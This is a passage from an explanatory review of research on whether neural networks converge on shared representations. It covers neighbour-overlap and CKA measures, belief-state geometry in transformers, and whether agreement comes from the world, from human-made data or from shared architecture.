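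In another test, on short synthetic videos, two frames generally had less common information the further apart they were in time. The researchers estimated common information from the length of the common code. That measure gave 15 bits for the image pairs with 8.9 bits in common, so the trend in the videos is more informative than the estimated amounts.

### Agreement between image and language models

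Most experiments on convergence compare representations, the lists of numbers that networks compute from their inputs, rather than measuring mediation or redundancy. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), Huh, Cheung and colleagues proposed that as networks become more capable, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even if some learn from images and others from text.

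Their main evidence came from 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia. They gave the images to vision models and the captions to language models. For each image, they found the ten other images that the vision model represented most similarly. They then found the ten other captions that the language model represented most similarly to that image's caption, and counted how many of these belonged to the same ten images. More capable language models had a larger overlap with vision models.

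In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with one vision model and one language model and found an overlap of 13.5%, compared with about 1% by chance. A shared latent of only 3.8 bits, enough to specify one of 14 equally large categories, could produce this score. Suppose both models sort the images into the same 14 categories, such as animals, buildings and maps, and agree on nothing else. Each category then contains about 73 images, and if each model picks an image's ten neighbours at random from that image's category, their choices overlap by about 14%.

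Koepke and colleagues then expanded the search for neighbours to 15 million images, and the overlap between vision and language models fell to 0.8%. In a small collection, both models may match a photograph of a car to the only other car. In a large one, the vision model can find a car in the same pose, while the language model finds a caption about the same make. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still had overlaps of 35% to 62% in the larger collections.

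The researchers' conclusion that images and text share only coarse structure is right if it means that most of the fine detail differs, but the shared part isn't a fixed list of categories. In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) measured the overlap for collections of 256 to 16,384 images. If two models agreed only on fixed categories, doubling the collection would halve the overlap. For image and language models, each doubling reduced it by about a third. By the same calculation as before, their agreement was equivalent to sharing about two categories in the smallest collection and 14 in the largest. For two vision models, each doubling reduced the overlap by 14%. For language models that differed only in their random starting point, doubling made almost no difference.

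This calculation gives 12,000 categories for 15 million images. However, Koepke and colleagues found that most of the matches that remained in their largest collections were near-duplicates, such as the same picture cropped slightly differently.

They also studied ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, paired with detailed generated captions. For each model, they ranked all pairs of images by distance, then correlated the rankings. The correlation between an image model and a language model was only 51% to 58% as high as between two vision models. Longer captions helped, but only up to 100 to 250 words. When the researchers kept just the three strongest directions of variation in each representation, the correlation was 0.75, and it fell to 0.55 when they included the rest. The agreement is concentrated in very few dimensions, as it would be if the models shared a compact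 latent. Models that learn from the same kind of data also agree on the remaining dimensions, so those dimensions aren't noise.

It is less clear that the agreement keeps growing. Koepke and colleagues tested 55 language models and found that, when they measured capability by reasoning benchmarks, recent models no longer followed the upward trend Huh and colleagues reported.

### How the choice of measure changes the result

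Another common measure, centred kernel alignment (CKA), compares two networks' tables of inner products between inputs. It equals 1 if the representations are the same apart from rotation and overall scale. But networks with nothing in common can score highly too. If two programs each assign 4,096 random numbers to each of 1,024 images, their CKA is about 0.8, because there are so many dimensions that some match by chance.

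Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, point out that this makes wider networks look more alike. Deeper networks have a similar advantage, because researchers usually compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. Gröger and colleagues corrected for both effects in 204 pairs of vision and language models:

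1. They shuffled the captions so that they no longer belonged to the images.
2. They recalculated the best match over all pairs of layers, and repeated this for many shuffles.
3. They set the zero of the scale at the score that only 5% of the shuffles exceeded.

The correction lowered CKA's correlation with the language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45, but the correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues conclude that networks are converging on which inputs are close together, but not on the distances between them.

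Shi and colleagues found that this correction can itself remove a trend. CKA's chance score, which is its score on shuffled data, depends on how many dimensions a layer effectively uses. The layer with the highest chance score therefore sets the zero point, even if the best genuine match is in another layer. In the LLaMA-1 family of language models, the correction changed the correlation between size and CKA from 0.68 to −0.85. When Shi and colleagues compared fixed layers instead, the correction didn't change the trend's direction in any of four families. Whether distances converge is therefore still an open question.

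A routine choice in preparing the data matters just as much. Huh and colleagues limited extreme values before comparing representations. When Shi and colleagues skipped this step for another model family, BLOOMZ, the trends at middle layers reversed, from 0.70 to −1.00 for CKA and from 0.84 to −0.92 for the neighbour measure. A result that depends on such a choice is poor evidence that larger networks are approaching the same model of the world.

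They also examined a measure that *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) uses as evidence of large-scale agreement. This measure compares minimum spanning trees, the shortest sets of links that connect all the inputs. About 88% of the links two networks shared joined an input to its nearest neighbour, so the measure mostly repeats the neighbour test.

### Same information, different distances

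Two networks can share a latent and still disagree about distances, because a variable contains the same information after someone stretches it.

Shi and colleagues show this with a simple network that uses one linear map to compress an input into a shorter list of numbers and a second to rebuild it. As with the coordinates for film ratings, the second map can offset any invertible change to the first, so the distances between compressed inputs can change while the outputs stay the same. Under ordinary training, the random starting weights determine how those distances are stretched. Shi and colleagues compared 48 pairs of networks at each sample size, and no pair agreed on distances or neighbours, however much data the networks learned from. With enough data, though, both networks in a pair kept almost the same information, and a linear formula could convert one representation into the other.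 When weight decay, a penalty on large weights, was added, the distances agreed reliably from 4,096 examples onwards.

Different training objectives can also cause a lasting disagreement. Shi and colleagues compared two objectives that both reward a network for recognising related inputs, using a small artificial world where they could calculate the best solutions. No pair of learners ranked all 28 distances between eight test inputs in the same order with up to 268 million examples, but 94 of 96 pairs did with 17 billion. The distances themselves never became the same, because the two objectives stretch them by different amounts.

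A low similarity score is therefore weak evidence against a shared latent, unless researchers have also tried to translate one representation into the other. A high score doesn't prove that the networks share a compact latent, because two networks that pass on most of their input will have similar representations even if neither has summarised anything.

### Belief states in transformers

When researchers generate the data themselves, they know which latent an efficient learner should find. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (2024), Shai and colleagues trained a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to predict the next symbol from a hidden Markov process with three states. The correct beliefs about the hidden state form a fractal. Shai and colleagues fitted a linear map from the network's internal activations to these beliefs,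 and the map's output reproduced the fractal, though the network had seen only symbols.

A second process had belief states that predict the same next symbol but different later symbols. The network distinguished these too, although the information was spread over several layers. It had learned more than its immediate task seemed to require.

Riechers, Elliott and Shai later compared transformers with recurrent networks, an older design that reads one symbol at a time, in *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations* (2025). The arrangement of belief states was largely the same in both. This is strong evidence that separate learners can converge on a latent even without human-made data or a shared architecture.

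However, the researchers built the compact latent into the data, and efficient predictors of the same process have to store equivalent information. Other theorems give similar guarantees for more realistic training methods. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) describes results showing that representations converge at the best possible solution if a suitable process generated the data, but adds that the range of settings in which networks converge is not fully known. *Approximate Homomorphisms and Convergent Representations in Transducers* (2026) studies whether, for systems that respond to actions, all the hidden-state models with the same behaviour share some structure. Nobody knows the process that generates photographs or text, so we can't use these results to predict how much agreement to expect there.

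### The world, the data or the architecture

Networks trained on natural data might share latents because the world contains compact ones, because people with shared concepts produced the data, or because the networks have similar designs.

Li, Vu and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of shared data directly in *Exploring Causes of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models*. They trained pairs of small networks of the same design and varied the fraction of training examples each pair shared. The networks' representations were generally more similar when the overlap was larger, in both image classifiers and small language models.

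In a second experiment, both networks in a pair saw the same images, each showing a coloured shape and a digit, but learned different labels. Similarity was lowest when one network learned to name the shape and the other learned to name the digit, and it rose as the labels overlapped more. Across all the experiments, the mutual information between overlap and similarity was 0.36 for shared examples, 0.57 for shared labels and 0.75 when both varied together. These figures measure how well overlap predicts similarity, not how much overlap increases similarity.

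The second result supports Harwood's view that goals affect which concepts a mind forms. But it isn't a fair test of Wentworth's claim, which is about goals that reward general capabilities, because a network that only has to name shapes doesn't need any information about digits.

The evidence is mixed on whether shared architecture explains the similarity between trained networks. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports an average CKA of 0.612 between trained language models and 0.864 between untrained ones, and attributes much of the similarity to their shared design. Untrained networks may also agree because random projections roughly preserve inner products, so each network keeps the similarities already in its input. By contrast, *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities* (2026) uses a measure based on displacements between representations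 and finds almost no similarity between untrained networks. Architecture alone therefore can't explain the agreement between trained networks on that measure.

*Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) finds that architecture family predicts similarity between models better than training organisation or data source does. But the comparison covers only a few models, and models with similar architectures often have similar training data and tasks.

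Comparing image models with language models reduces the direct overlap in training data, but people produced both kinds of data. Photographers choose what to photograph, and caption writers choose what to mention. If both care about dogs and ignore the pattern of the gravel under them, the two models will agree about dogs even if gravel has equally good latents. *Displacement Geometry* acknowledges that separating shared data from shared structure in the world remains an open problem. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) suggests a more modest reading of convergence, in which models share a statistical model of whatever generates their observations. For internet data, the generating process includes human choices.

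Under this explanation, the agreement could still be useful. Engineers who want to find the concept "tree" in a network trained on human data may not mind that the network learned it from people. But the agreement would not be evidence that a mind with a different source of data would form the same concept.

### Experiments that could tell the explanations apart

Each explanation predicts a different pattern of results when researchers change one part of the experiment:

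| Change | Latents in the world | Human-made data | Shared architecture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train on recordings that nobody selected or captioned | Agreement stays | Agreement falls | Agreement stays |
| Train very different architectures on the same data | Agreement stays | Agreement stays | Agreement falls |
| Leave the networks untrained | Agreement falls | Agreement falls | Agreement stays |

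Researchers have tried the third change, but the results depend on the measure. The belief-state experiments make the first two changes at once, but only on artificial data. The comparisons between image and language models are less varied than they look, because all 17 vision models that Shi and colleagues used are transformers, like the language models. A better experiment would train a transformer and a very different network on data such as weather measurements or footage from fixed cameras, with no recordings in common.

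The theory of natural latents suggests a sharper test. Researchers could train two networks on the same photographs and round many of the first network's variables to a few possible values each. They could then measure how well each variable can be determined from the left half of a photograph, from the right half, and from the second network's variables. If natural latents explain the agreement between networks, the variables that can be determined from either half alone should be much easier to determine from the second network than the others. Shared data and shared architecture don't obviously predict this difference, because they are the same for every variable in the comparison.

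The error bound for approximate latents also limits how uncertain the translation can be. This limit depends on how well each half determines the variable and how much of the halves' shared information the second network's variables don't explain.

The unexplained information is the hardest part to measure. Kleinman and colleagues note that the number of samples needed to estimate mutual information grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. They instead trained a program to predict the known factors from the network's codes, which gives a lower bound on the information the codes contain about those factors. A lower bound is enough to show redundancy, because it proves that the information is there. To show mediation, researchers would have to prove that no shared information is left over, and a program that finds none may have failed to detect it.
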